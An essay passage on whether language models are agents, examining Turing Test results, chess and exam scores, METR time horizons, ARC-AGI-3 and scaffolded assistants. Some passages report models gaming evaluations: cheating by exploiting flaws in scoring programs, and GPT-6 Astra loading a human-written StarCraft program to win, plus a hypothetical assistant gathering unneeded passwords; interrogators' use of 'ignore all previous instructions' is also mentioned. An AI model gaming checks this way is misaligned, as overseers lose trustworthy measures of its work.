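Wong gives the best argument for inferring agency from a pass, which is that thinking is a form of agency, so a test of thinking is also a test of agency. We ordinarily judge whether people can think by talking to them, as in a job interview. If a machine converses as well as a person, we have no better grounds for saying that the person thinks than that the machine does. Wong sees no reason in principle why a machine could not have mental agency without first having a body to move, even though humans and other animals develop bodily agency first.

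The argument holds the machine to no higher standard than we hold strangers, and it does not require the machine to have feelings or a body. But it works only if several inferences all hold. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, describes the test as strictly a test of language use, which is a sign of understanding, which is in turn a sign of thinking. Wong's argument adds an inference from thinking to agency. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of each of these three inferences, given the one before, should be only about 51 per cent sure that the machine is an agent.

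The final inference, from thinking to agency, can also fail, because not all thoughts are actions. Wong's example is a solution that comes to someone whose mind is wandering. If a machine had thoughts only in that way, it would think without doing anything. The transcript of a Turing test would look the same whether the machine had worked out its reply or the reply had just come to it.

People who doubt that machines act can use the link between thought and agency to argue that machines don't think. Aeon's *Can computers think?* answers no, on the ground that computers can't actually do anything. Someone who agrees with Wong that thinking is a form of doing, and with Aeon's essay that machines do nothing, will conclude that a machine can pass the test without thinking. Since the link can be used to argue in either direction, anyone who infers agency from thought needs independent reasons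 to hold that passing shows thought.

### Block's machine

For Ned Block's look-up machine, programmers first write down every sensible conversation that could fit into a test of a given length. Each time the interrogator types something, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything said so far and prints its next line. The machine would pass, because every line it prints comes from a conversation that an intelligent person judged sensible. All the intelligence belongs to the programmers, because the machine only looks up what they wrote.

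Such a machine is impossible to build. In the fifteen-minute games in San Diego, an interrogator typically sent each witness about eleven messages. If the interrogator had only a thousand sensible messages to choose from at each turn, the list would have to cover 1,000¹¹, or 10³³, different sequences of messages, which is far more than any existing storage could hold. A language model differs from this list in that it is much smaller and replies to sentences that nobody has written before.

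Block's example shows that a machine could conceivably pass the test without thinking, so inferring thinking from a pass relies on assumptions about how the machine produces its replies. It doesn't show that GPT-4.5 can't think. The example is a stronger objection to inferring agency from a pass. Even someone who insists that the look-up machine "thinks" in some minimal sense will find it hard to say that it does anything of its own when it insults an interrogator, because a programmer chose the insult long before the interrogator sat down.

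*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) describes some artificial agents that aim to keep as many courses of action open as possible and others that aim for the highest reward. The first kind can perform just as well as the second while behaving in far more varied ways, so one could not tell from a score alone which kind had earned it. The paper also notes that circumstances can prevent a system from doing what it is able to do. The imitation game is an extreme case, since participants can only type.

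### The Chinese Room

John Searle's 1980 thought experiment was about understanding. As *Intelligence across humans and machines* summarises it, a person who knows only English sits in a room with an instruction book for handling Chinese writing. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person follows the book to pass out good answers. To those outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, and it would pass the Turing Test. But the person inside understands no Chinese, and Searle concluded that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding.

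A well-known reply is that the person is only part of the system, and that the whole room, book included, might understand Chinese even though the person does not. Philosophers still disagree about this. The example is an odd one for agency because the room clearly contains an agent, the person who chooses to look up symbols and copy them out. But if the answer on the slip of paper is a promise to meet for dinner on Friday, the person has only copied the symbols and has not promised anything.

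If one agrees with Searle that the machine understands nothing, the Chinese Room thus threatens the claim that it acts for reasons. As Wong explains, on standard accounts a system cannot have reasons without some understanding. The example does not threaten the claim that a machine is an agent in a looser sense. A bacterium understands nothing either, but on Burge's account of primitive agency it may still act. Someone who accepts Searle's conclusion can consistently hold that a chatbot is an agent in the way that a bacterium is. Passing the Turing Test would be a strange reason to think so, however, since this kind of agency does not require the ability to pass.

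### What the judges contribute

A more practical worry is that people attribute agency too readily. Viewers of Heider and Simmel's moving shapes tend to report that a big triangle is bullying the others, and people tend to respond to chatbots in the same way. Researchers call this the ELIZA effect, after a 1960s program whose users credited it with human qualities.

Over-attribution does not explain GPT-4.5's result very well. An interrogator who saw a mind behind any fluent text would see one behind both witnesses and would still have to choose which was human. If the ELIZA effect decided these games, ELIZA should have done well, but it lost most of them. Many of the interrogators who did pick ELIZA said they chose it because it did not behave as they expected an AI to, including one who wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude."

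The tendency is more misleading at the next stage, when someone reads the result as a sign of agency. The interrogators judged which witness was human, not whether either was an agent, and their choices depended on something other than agency. GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA, yet few people who believe machines can be agents would call the two equally good candidates. The human witnesses lost to GPT-4.5 in nearly three out of four games, and nobody takes that as evidence against their agency. *Building a robotic self* similarly concludes that Turing's test measured people's attribution of intelligence, or human-likeness, rather than intelligence itself.

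Wong raises the opposite worry, that a test of human-likeness is biased against agents unlike humans. He asks why being indistinguishable from one kind of agent in conversation should be the test of agency in general. One could equally well compare a system's movements with those of an animal. A honeybee would lose every imitation game, and so would an intelligent alien that lacked everyday human knowledge, such as what a lunch spot is. Failing the Turing Test is therefore hardly evidence against agency. Dennett's intentional stance avoids this bias because it can apply to a system whether or not the system resembles a human.

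### Longer games and expert judges

Defenders of the test can answer that these objections apply to short games with lay judges, and that a machine that passed after hours of questioning by experts could not be relying on simple tricks. The interrogators in San Diego did not question the witnesses very hard. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The most common reasons they gave for their verdicts concerned the witness's style of writing. Interrogators were right most often when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few did so.

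Jones and Bergen argue that tricks alone could not have produced a pass, because the machine had to seem more human than half of the real people it faced. This does not quite follow, because if interrogators decide largely on style, a machine with the right style can beat a real person who writes stiffly. Jones and Bergen themselves wonder whether the human witnesses would have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had received the same instruction to play an introverted 19-year-old.

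A harder test would help to settle this, but experts might not catch the machine. In Jones and Bergen's data, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted who judged correctly, although they recruited no specialists in AI or psychology. Rapaport finds that some experts think language models have not passed, because their output still lacks important features of cognition, while some non-experts are "credulous". Wong thinks expert judges are irrelevant, because a specialist who recognises a chatbot from its prose has not discovered a lack of agency, just as a philosopher who can tell whether someone trained at Harvard or Heidelberg has not. Turing also said in 1952 that he wanted judges who were not experts on machines.

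Suppose a machine did survive a long test of this kind. Prepared jokes and evasions, which earlier chatbots used in competitions, would run out within the hour, and Wong already thinks that ChatGPT does not depend on such tricks. The first half of his argument would then be much stronger, because it would be very hard to explain how a machine could discuss anything for hours without crediting it with something like thought. Extra hours would add much less to the claim that it has aims of its own, because a machine might sustain a role that someone else chose for it, as a good actor can all evening. Some researchers have redesigned the conversation to test for more than human-likeness, but simply lengthening it does not change the machine's task.

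Evidence from outside the game can also strengthen the case for thought. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 comment in Nature by Chen, Belkin and colleagues, adds such evidence. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes the three tiers it uses. The lowest includes adequate conversation, at the level of the Turing Test. The second requires expert work such as gold-medal performance in olympiads, and the third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues hold that leading models already meet the first two, and conclude that "by reasonable standards" there are now artificial systems with general intelligence (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

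Their case for intelligence draws on broader evidence than a chat could supply, but it does not establish agency in the strict senses. According to Johnson, they regard many qualities we associate with human thought as inessential to general intelligence. The fewer human qualities a definition requires, the less we learn about a system's other human qualities when it meets that definition. A model could meet both of the lower tiers by winning olympiad medals and conversing well without ever having chosen a problem for itself.

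### Where the aim of passing came from

In the Turing Test, the machine did not choose the problem. Jones and Bergen used two prompts for the language models, and both set the goal of convincing the interrogator that the model was human. In the games that GPT-4.5 won most often, the prompt also specified how to do this, including the use of slang.

In the games without a persona, the prompt told GPT-4.5 and LLaMa that they were in a Turing Test and gave them the rules and the day's news, but the models had to work out for themselves how to seem human. Interrogators picked the human in more than 60 per cent of these games. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a news article about the study, Benjamin Bergen said that the models can appear human-like but have "maybe not as much the ability to figure out what it would take". His remark bears on agency as well as conversation,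 because working out how to reach a goal is part of what Dung calls planning. This evidence suggests that the people who wrote the persona prompt did much of that planning for the models.

The evidence is limited to two models and one basic prompt. Among Prolific participants, the models without a persona did not do significantly worse than chance. GPT-5 never played without the persona, and a newer model might well work out, without being told, that it should make typing errors and say it knows little. That would be better evidence of agency than the 73 per cent result, because the model would have found its own way to a goal, even though someone else had set the goal.

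Jones and Bergen deny that the persona prompt undermines the pass. They argue that every AI system needs some programming or instruction, and that a language model with no prompt would fail for the trivial reason that it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model, which would then need no prompt. These are good answers to the charge that the machine cheated, but they don't show that it is autonomous in the strict sense, since training the persona in would only move the developers' instruction from the prompt to the weights. Whether a goal that arrives through training can become the system's own is a question about how models are built, so we can't answer it from the transcript of a game.

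An aim given from outside doesn't rule out that the machine is an agent either. The experimenters also gave the human witnesses their aim, telling them to convince the interrogator that they were human, and nobody doubts that the witnesses were agents. The difference is that they had their own reasons for accepting it. The undergraduates wanted course credit and the Prolific workers wanted to be paid, and any of them could have quit if they decided it wasn't worth the trouble.

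## Reading scores on chess, exams and long tasks

Developers test language models on exam papers, chess games and long programming jobs. As in the Turing Test, someone other than the model sets the aim. High scores impress people partly because humans usually need years of effort to earn them. Scores vary a good deal between kinds of test, and language models don't beat experts at chess, despite the popular belief that they beat experts at everything.

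### How well language models play chess

Chess players measure strength in Elo ratings, which predict results. A player rated R should average 1 / (1 + 10^((R′ − R)/400)) points per game against an opponent rated R′, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. A player who is 400 rating points ahead should score about ten points in every eleven games.

In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had leading general-purpose models play 32 games each against engines, programs built only for chess. They tied the ratings to the scale of Lichess, an online chess site. With high reasoning effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2071. The median grandmaster on Lichess is rated 2730, and under the rating formula Gemini would be expected to score between four and five points in a hundred games against such a player. With only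 32 games, the usual margin of error for Gemini's rating is about 175 points either way, so the results don't establish that Gemini is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, but both are still well below the median grandmaster.

Dedicated chess engines do far better than language models if they can examine enough positions before each move. Stockfish, one of the best, rated about the same as the language models, at 2085, when Bhaskar and colleagues limited it to 100 positions. With 1,000 positions it reached 2597, and they used a million when they wanted a reliable evaluation.

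Still, the models have improved quickly. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) reports tests run a year earlier. The strongest model it rated, OpenAI's o3 at low effort, reached 758 on a different scale, and most of the others could not reliably beat an opponent that chose its moves at random. In *ChessArena* (2025), Maia-1100, a small program that imitates modest human players, ranked first.

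Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested whether models follow the rules by asking for one move in each of 1,500 positions. A third of the positions were familiar, each having occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. Another third came from playing ten random moves for each side, and the rest had pieces placed at random on the board. The table gives the share of illegal moves.

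| System | Familiar positions | After random moves | Pieces scattered at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| Lc0 (dedicated engine) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rules of chess are the same in every position, so a player who has mastered them should not break them more often in an unusual position. The figures somewhat exaggerate the problem, because both language models ran at their lowest reasoning settings and some of Claude's "illegal" moves were answers in invalid notation. GPT-5 did much better with more reasoning, but in the scattered positions it still lost the equivalent of three pawns per move on average, with each illegal move counted as ten pawns.

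Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* says that language models rely on pattern recognition and "intuition", much as people do, whereas chess engines calculate by brute force. This account is consistent with the models' good results in familiar positions. The comparison with people is less convincing, because people who know the rules seldom forget them in unusual positions.

### Exam marks

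When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it claimed "human-level performance" on a wide range of professional and academic exams, as Barandiaran and Almendros recount. According to OpenAI's technical report, the model scored 710 out of 800 for reading and writing on the SAT, which many American universities use for admissions, and 700 for mathematics. By 2025, Barandiaran and Almendros report, leading models matched or exceeded human accuracy on many tests of reasoning and common sense, and in medicine they often did better than the average specialist at particular tasks.

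An exam mark is harder to interpret for a model than for a school-leaver. Past papers and worked answers are widely available online, and outsiders rarely know which of them a developer used in training. Pleiss and colleagues chose chess partly to avoid this problem, since public databases show which positions are common. If exams resemble chess in this respect, a paper full of familiar question types will make a model look more able than it is.

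A school-leaver who scores 700 has also registered for the exam, revised for it and arrived at the right place on time. We readily take the mark as a sign of an agent at work because these actions led to it, although the exam tested none of them. The model took none of these steps, because a researcher entered the questions.

### What the examiner decides in advance

In Kolasani and colleagues' chess test, the examiner settles the goal, the allowed actions and the scoring before play begins. The goal is to win, and only checkmate counts as a win. At each turn, the model may look at the board, list the legal moves or make a move, and the software rejects anything else. A game that is unfinished after 100 moves by each side counts as a draw. A win earns one point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. Against the random player, o3 at low effort won 27 games and drew 3, so it scored 95 per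 cent.

The model cannot resign, offer a draw or ask to stop. If it fails three times in a row to name a permitted action, it loses, and the researchers record an error in following instructions. A model that declined to play would get the same result. The score therefore counts unwillingness as inability, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to know whether the system can choose.

Each of the examiner's decisions also affects the score. In *ChessArena*, 30.7 per cent of the moves by Qwen3-8B-Chess, a small chess-trained model, were illegal when it had to work out the legal moves for itself, compared with 0.2 per cent when the examiner supplied a list. By contrast, the organisers of Game Arena, a contest between AI models, allowed no tools and did not check moves for the models in their 2025 chess ratings, according to Chessdom. The limit on game length matters too. Qwen2.5-Max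 drew 29 of its 30 games against Kolasani and colleagues' random player, mostly because it failed to finish them within the limit of 200 half-moves. Its games lasted 197 half-moves on average.

An exam has the same parts: the questions, the permitted materials, the mark scheme and the clock. Human candidates are agents even though they work within these limits, but we know that from the rest of their lives. A mark would look the same whether or not the candidate had chosen to take the exam.

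### How an engine finds a good move

A dedicated chess engine can play at an expert level without any such say. It searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn.

Suppose that White can either castle or capture a knight. If White castles, Black has two sensible replies, which lead to positions worth +20 and +50 to White. If White takes the knight, Black can reply with a weak move that leaves White at +300, or capture White's queen, which leaves White at −600. The engine scores each of White's moves by the reply that is worst for White. Castling is therefore worth min(20, 50) = 20 and the capture min(300, −600) = −600, so the engine castles. Real engines search many moves deep, alternating in this way between White's best move and Black's best reply. They also save time by dropping lines that cannot change the choice. Once the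 engine has found that castling guarantees +20, it can abandon the capture as soon as it finds the reply worth −600.

People wrote the scoring function for Deep Blue, the first engine to defeat a world champion. AlphaZero later learned its own by playing against itself, and Stockfish now uses a neural network too. A good enough network hardly needs search. Bhaskar and colleagues took one from the engine Leela Chess Zero, and it reached a rating of 2987 in their tests, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026).

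A chess engine receives a position and computes, with no step at which it could decide whether to play or whether winning is worth the trouble, though it may help an onlooker to suppose that the engine wants to keep its queen. For example, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gave several systems a board with a white pawn on White's back rank, where no pawn can legally stand. Stockfish scored the position at +511. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other language models also returned numbers, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the position as illegal. The reply format had a field for errors, so even Gemini's refusal was an answer that the examiners had allowed for.

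Bhaskar and colleagues built a chess engine, QUEEN, that gives reasons for its moves, which makes it seem closer to a human player. It joins Leela's network to a small language model and has a rating of 2697, close to that of the median grandmaster. QUEEN writes a few sentences about a position, then names its move. In a sense, it can answer Anscombe's question "Why?", and its answers don't just describe the network's choice. In positions with at least five good moves, QUEEN chose a different move from the network more than half the time. But the language model contributes little of the skill. When the researchers removed the network from an early version, its rating fell from 1782 to 514 and it lost every game. QUEEN's reasons also explain only why one move is better than another for a player who is trying to win, and its designers gave it that goal.

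### Engines and elephants

Chess engines thus excel at a demanding task without being agents in the strict sense, and many animals are agents but could not sit an exam. An elephant choosing a path to water, for example, would count as an agent on most accounts of agency. Barandiaran and Almendros take up the elephant example from the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1990 paper *Elephants Don't Play Chess*. They point out that elephants have rich and complex mental lives, and that minds arose in nature through the evolution of agency, not through chess.

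A result is evidence of agency only to the extent that agents are more likely than non-agents to produce it. Agents are less likely than non-agents to play strong chess, since hardly any agents can play and the best players are engines.

A defender of language models may answer that chess engines are too narrow to be a fair comparison. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a division that lasted for decades, in which machines won at closed, rule-bound tasks while people remained better at open conversation and common sense. Language models have ended that division. Anyone who dismissed Deep Blue because it could only play chess needs a different argument against a system that also translates poems and explains jokes.

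This answer rebuts one careless objection, but greater breadth is still only more capability, and people still set the tasks. Barandiaran and Almendros accept nearly all of the recent results, yet deny that language models are autonomous agents because of how the models work.

### What capability scores contribute

Capability scores are still useful, because some kinds of agency require particular capabilities. For example, a system can't plan if it can't represent the consequences of a move, and on the standard account, it can't act for reasons if it understands nothing.

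In a study relevant to planning, Bhaskar and colleagues gave models 1,000 chess puzzles and checked the whole sequence of moves that each model predicted for both sides. Gemini 3.1 Pro's sequence had no serious mistakes in 67 per cent of the puzzles, and GPT-5.6 Sol's had none in 65 per cent. This is decent evidence that these models can work out how one step prepares for another, at least in chess. The results don't show whether they do so when nobody has set them a puzzle.

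Low scores can also count against agency. Wong observes that in humans and higher animals, a general ability rests on more specific ones. Someone who plays the Queen's Gambit well, for example, also knows how a bishop moves. If a machine has the general ability without the specific ones, Wong thinks we should doubt that the general ability is agentive. The illegal moves that Pleiss and colleagues recorded look like such a case, at least for models that do little reasoning before they answer. This argument has limits, since an elephant's failure at chess is no evidence that it can't plan a journey.

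### METR's time horizon

Some benchmark makers call their tests "agentic". The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt. It summarizes their construction as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". The definition is close to the engineering sense of agency, with learning added. Kolasani and colleagues call their chess test agentic because the model chooses among its three permitted actions, so a test with that label may require little agency.

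The best-known measure of this kind comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t, the model's estimated chance of success is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where b determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when t equals h, so h is called the model's 50 per cent time horizon.

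In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length.

These figures describe how long the tasks take a person, although people often misread them as how long a model can work by itself. A model may finish a day's work in minutes or spend far longer on it. A model with a long horizon can complete tasks in which a person would have to take many steps in the right order, notice mistakes and recover from them. That is more than an exam usually requires, but the people testing the model still set the goal and decide what counts as reaching it.

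Deciding what counts as success has become difficult because models sometimes cheat, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 differed widely depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated, and METR did not regard the figures as robust. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at eight-hour tasks, succeeds without cheating in four, cheats in three and fails in three. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 57 per cent if those runs are excluded. The scoring rule alone could therefore put the estimated horizon above or below eight hours.

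Cheating may be better evidence about agency than the score is. 24tv.ua's *GPT-6 Astra от OpenAI заставили играть в видеоигру* reports on a contest in which models have an hour to write a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. GPT-6 Astra's code loaded a strong program that a human had written in 2020. The organiser restored an earlier version of the code and let the model continue. The software in Kolasani and colleagues' chess test would have blocked such a shortcut, but in the StarCraft contest the model was able to find a way to win that the organiser had not intended. This resembles goal-directedness, because the model pursued the same goal by different means. But the goal was still to win the organiser's contest, and a training process that rewards winning would tend to produce such shortcuts whether or not the system cares about anything.

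### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, does not tell the solver the rules or how to win, unlike every other test so far. The solver sees an unfamiliar game on a coloured grid and has a few actions available. It has to try things, watch what changes, form an idea of what the game is about and then act on that idea. The score depends on how efficiently the solver plays compared with people, so pressing buttons at random for long enough to win still scores low.

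Barandiaran and Almendros mention an earlier system, from 2020, that mastered several computer games without knowing the rules beforehand. But that system learned from a running score, so its designers had in effect told it what to aim for. In ARC-AGI-3, the solver must also work out the aim.

People can solve all the games. Pleiss and colleagues note that the best models scored below 1 per cent when the benchmark came out. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July 2026. In September, the foundation published two results for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the prompt as the record of a game gets longer.

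The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the figure to compare with other models, and even that is more than a hundred times the best score of six months earlier. The remaining 37 points came from software around the same model, so how well GPT-6 Astra can work out what an unfamiliar game is about depends heavily on the harness used with it. OpenAI described the benchmark as saturated. The foundation added that it was not calling Astra an artificial general intelligence.

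In January 2025, Wong gave three reasons why researchers remained unconvinced that ChatGPT is an agent or intelligent. One was its poor performance on the ARC puzzles, the predecessors of these games. The results above largely remove that reason, at least for the newest models. His other two reasons, that people are easily fooled and that we don't fully understand how these models work, do not depend on scores.

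### Whether agentic benchmarks test for agency

Wong also has an objection that would apply even to a perfect score. He argues that researchers call a test an agency benchmark because its tasks would involve agency if a person did them. A test of holiday planning, for example, counts as a test of agency because planning a holiday is something a person does. He finds it unclear how such benchmarks give us "a more specific or even an independent grasp" on whether a language model is an agent. They show only that the model completes tasks we normally describe in the language of action. The sat-nav supports his point, since it would score near the top of a benchmark for plotting routes, which we call planning when a person does it.

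The objection is strongest against tests in which the examiner has fixed everything, such as an exam or Kolasani and colleagues' chess games. It is weaker against ARC-AGI-3, because a sat-nav does nothing without a destination, whereas a solver in these games is given no aim and has to find one. A person would guess the game's aim and drop the guess if it failed. If a machine does the same across dozens of unfamiliar games, supposing that it pursues a goal helps us predict what it will do next, and for Dennett that is most of what it means to be an agent. Long tasks provide similar evidence, because a job that would take a person two days is likely to contain many of the disturbances that a goal-directed system has to withstand.

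These results are partial evidence for agency in the looser senses, provided that we look at how a system gets its score. Two systems could both complete half of METR's eight-hour tasks, and so have the same time horizon, even if one kept at a problem and corrected its errors while the other recognised a familiar type of job and produced a stock solution at once. We could tell them apart from the logs of their runs. Changing the goal halfway through a task would make the difference clearer, but these benchmarks don't do that.

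These scores provide much less evidence for autonomy in the strict sense. A solver that works out that it must bring the blue square to the door has found the goal the game's designer chose, and it was looking for a goal because someone had set it to play.

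## Examining how the system is built and where its goals come from

The prompts, code and training records behind a system often show whose goal it was pursuing, which a Turing Test score does not. An assessor can specify what is being assessed, trace each goal to its source, and then check what the system keeps doing when nobody prompts it.

Suppose a small online shop leaves an AI assistant running overnight with the instruction "Keep the website working". The assistant is a language model in a scaffold. Every ten minutes, a timer in the scaffold calls the model, which reads its notes from the previous round, checks the site, repairs what it can and writes new notes.

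### Naming the unit

"The assistant" could mean at least three things here. It could be the model, a file of weights that may be serving a law firm and a school at the same moment. It could be a running copy of the model, which exists only while the software is computing a reply. Or it could be the model together with its scaffold, which lasts all night and could outlast the original model, since the developer could swap in a newer one at 2 a.m. that would continue from the same notes. Anyone who says that the assistant "wanted to save the site" should say which of these they mean.

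Barandiaran and Almendros find the same difficulty with ChatGPT. The software turns the user's text into a grid of numbers, the transformer applies a stack of fixed operations to that grid, and the hardware runs in the same way whatever it is computing. Neither the text, the transformer, nor the hardware marks itself off from its surroundings as a bacterium does with its membrane. The formula "model plus harness", from van Duijn and colleagues, is convenient for engineers but leaves open whether the combination is an agent in any stricter sense.

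Abel (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argues that every property Barandiaran and colleagues required of an agent in 2009 depends on a frame of reference. The shop assistant's notes show how this could work. If we draw the system's boundary around the model alone, the notes are part of an environment it merely reacts to, but if we include the scaffold, they are part of the system's memory. The 2009 definition was supposed to avoid such choices by requiring an agent to create its own boundary. If that requirement is right, a system whose boundary we have to draw is not an agent. But if Abel is right, we have to choose a frame for bacteria too, so having to choose one for a machine doesn't show that it isn't an agent.

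The assessor should pick one unit to assess, such as the model or the whole system, and keep to it. Otherwise it is easy to object that a system lacks memory when only the model inside it does.

### Tracing each goal

The shop assistant has goals from five kinds of source.

| Goal | Source | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Give answers that people rate highly | Training reward | The developer's training records |
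| Never reveal customers' data | Developer's instructions | The text placed before the user's prompt |
| Keep the website working | User's prompt | The prompt itself |
| Check the site every ten minutes | Scaffold | The scaffold's code |
| Free some disk space, then restart the database | The model's own plan | Its notes and reasoning text |

Goals that a system acquires in training are the hardest to trace, because nothing in the weights is labelled as a goal and developers may not publish which behaviour they rewarded. Barandiaran and Almendros note that OpenAI has released very little about its models since GPT-3.

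The last goal in the table is the only one that no person chose. The model adopted it to keep the website working. If the shopkeeper withdrew the instruction, the assistant would have no reason to free any disk space. Barandiaran and Almendros would say that the assistant's purpose is derived, as a shopping list's purpose comes from the shopper. On their account, the model gets its purposes second-hand from the human texts it learned from, and a plan that it writes and then follows gets them third-hand.

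A goal that served nothing else in the table would be a better candidate for the system's own. For example, the assistant might start collecting passwords that it didn't need for any repair. The assessor would then have to ask whether training had rewarded something similar, perhaps by accident. The written plan may not fully explain what produced the behaviour, so the assessor should also edit the plan to see whether the next steps change.

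### What continues without a prompt

A plain chatbot stops running when its user stops writing to it. Barandiaran and Almendros compare such a model to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and recovers some of his agency through notes and photographs. They suggest asking a chatbot to think of a number and keep it secret. A plain chatbot has nowhere to store the number, so if it later says the number was 7, it has only just come up with it. The software saves some intermediate results to avoid processing the whole conversation again, but it could recompute them from the text, so they are not a private memory.

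The claim that there is "no internal state" still holds for the model by itself, which van Duijn and colleagues also describe as a memory-less function, but not for a model whose scaffold stores notes, as many scaffolds do in 2026. Such a system can write down 7 in a hidden file and read it an hour later.

The shop assistant also keeps working after the shopkeeper has gone to bed, but only because the timer activates it. Ferreira (September 2026) finds that most systems built for long tasks still start when something external activates them, such as a request, an event or a schedule. The timer is outside the model but inside the system formed by the model and its scaffold. Either way, needing a timer is weak evidence against agency, since people also get up when an alarm clock rings.

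The system's behavior after it starts is more informative. Ferreira imagines a personal assistant that picks up a critical warning from a system at work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and an alert that its user has not moved for hours. It should probably raise the work warning first, but if the messages said that a child was on the way to hospital, they should come first. The signals themselves don't determine this order, so the assistant has to judge what matters and whether to interrupt. A system that can do this is doing more than reacting, but it judges by what matters to its user. Similarly, the goal that persists overnight in the shop is still the shopkeeper's.

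### From chatbot to agent-like system

Barandiaran and Almendros list five additions that engineers use to turn chatbots into what the industry calls agents. Extended memory condenses earlier text into summaries and to-do lists so the model can keep track of a long task. For planning, the scaffold prompts the model to write out its steps before following them, or to draft several plans and compare them. In self-evaluation, the model rereads its output and corrects mistakes. Tools such as web browsers let the model affect things outside the conversation, and Barandiaran and Almendros think of these tools as the system's body. Finally, several models can check one another's work and select the best result.

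These additions help a system reach a goal, but none of them gives it one. Ferreira makes the related engineering point that a system may have memory, tools, planning and a feedback loop and still not behave as an agent in the stronger sense. For instance, it may store facts but have no way to determine when they are relevant. He thinks agency lies in how the parts are organised.

The additions also let errors build up when no person is there to catch them. Barandiaran and Almendros imagine a machine that is 98 per cent accurate at making a cake but still puts a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If each step succeeds 98 per cent of the time and no error can be repaired, a 50-step job has a 0.98⁵⁰ chance of success, or about 36 per cent.

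Barandiaran and Almendros reported in their 2025 paper that language models scored far below humans on agentic benchmarks. The 2026 results on long tasks and unfamiliar games have made that claim outdated, but their argument does not depend on performance.

### The three conditions applied

Barandiaran and Almendros accept that language models count as agents on one established view of the mind, which holds that thinking consists of drawing inferences from representations of the world. For example, someone who reads that it will rain and takes an umbrella has made such an inference, and a language model can make it too. Barandiaran and Almendros reject this view as too liberal because it does not separate actions from other events. They instead apply the three conditions of the 2009 definition: individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry.

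Individuality requires a system to produce or at least sustain itself. A language model depends on people for this, since technicians maintain the servers and nothing in an ordinary conversation helps keep the model in existence. Barandiaran and Almendros add that the model's activity does not directly affect it, because its weights stay the same however many people use it. They contrast this with human habits, which survive because we keep acting on them.

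The shop assistant's notes are a little like habits. What it writes at midnight influences what it does at one o'clock, including what it writes then. Van Duijn and colleagues also describe harnesses that use reinforcement learning to change how a system behaves, based on feedback from its own actions. Activity changes such systems, so this part of the argument holds only for plain chatbots. Still, the activity does not sustain them. A habit fades without exercise, but a file of notes stays on the disk even if nobody reads it, and the model would work as well as before if someone deleted the file.

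Normativity requires a system to generate its own standards of success, but a language model loses nothing by answering badly, and its developers chose the measure of error used to train it. Barandiaran and Almendros see a symptom of this in how chatbots continue after a mistake, even though they can often find it when asked.

That symptom has become less common. Barandiaran and Almendros note that developers now often build planning and self-evaluation into "reasoning" models. The shop assistant, too, would be of little use if it could not notice a failed repair. But a system can notice that it has missed a standard without having set that standard, as a spell-checker does. A system that had to earn the fees for its own servers, and went offline when it could not pay, would come closer to meeting the condition, because some of its standards would follow from what it needed to keep running.

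The third condition, interactional asymmetry, requires the system to be the source of its interactions with its environment. Barandiaran and Almendros think language models partly meet it. They picture a model rolling downhill from the prompt, along a path fixed except for some randomness. But each token it produces becomes part of the next input, so the model also reshapes the slope as it rolls. The five additions increase this effect. For example, the shop assistant determines much of what it will read next by choosing which pages to open, and it writes its own notes.

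"Purely reactive" poorly describes a system that has spent six hours selecting most of its own inputs. Barandiaran and Almendros would still deny that it acts, because they think an agent must guide its behavior by its own norms. Their case against the systems of 2026 therefore rests almost entirely on individuality and normativity. They leave open whether some future digital system could be an agent.

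### A library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros call a language model an "interlocutor automaton" or a "library-that-talks". An automaton can carry out complicated operations without supervision but cannot set its own norms. The model is an interlocutor both because it converses with people and because it stands between them and the vast body of writing in its training data.

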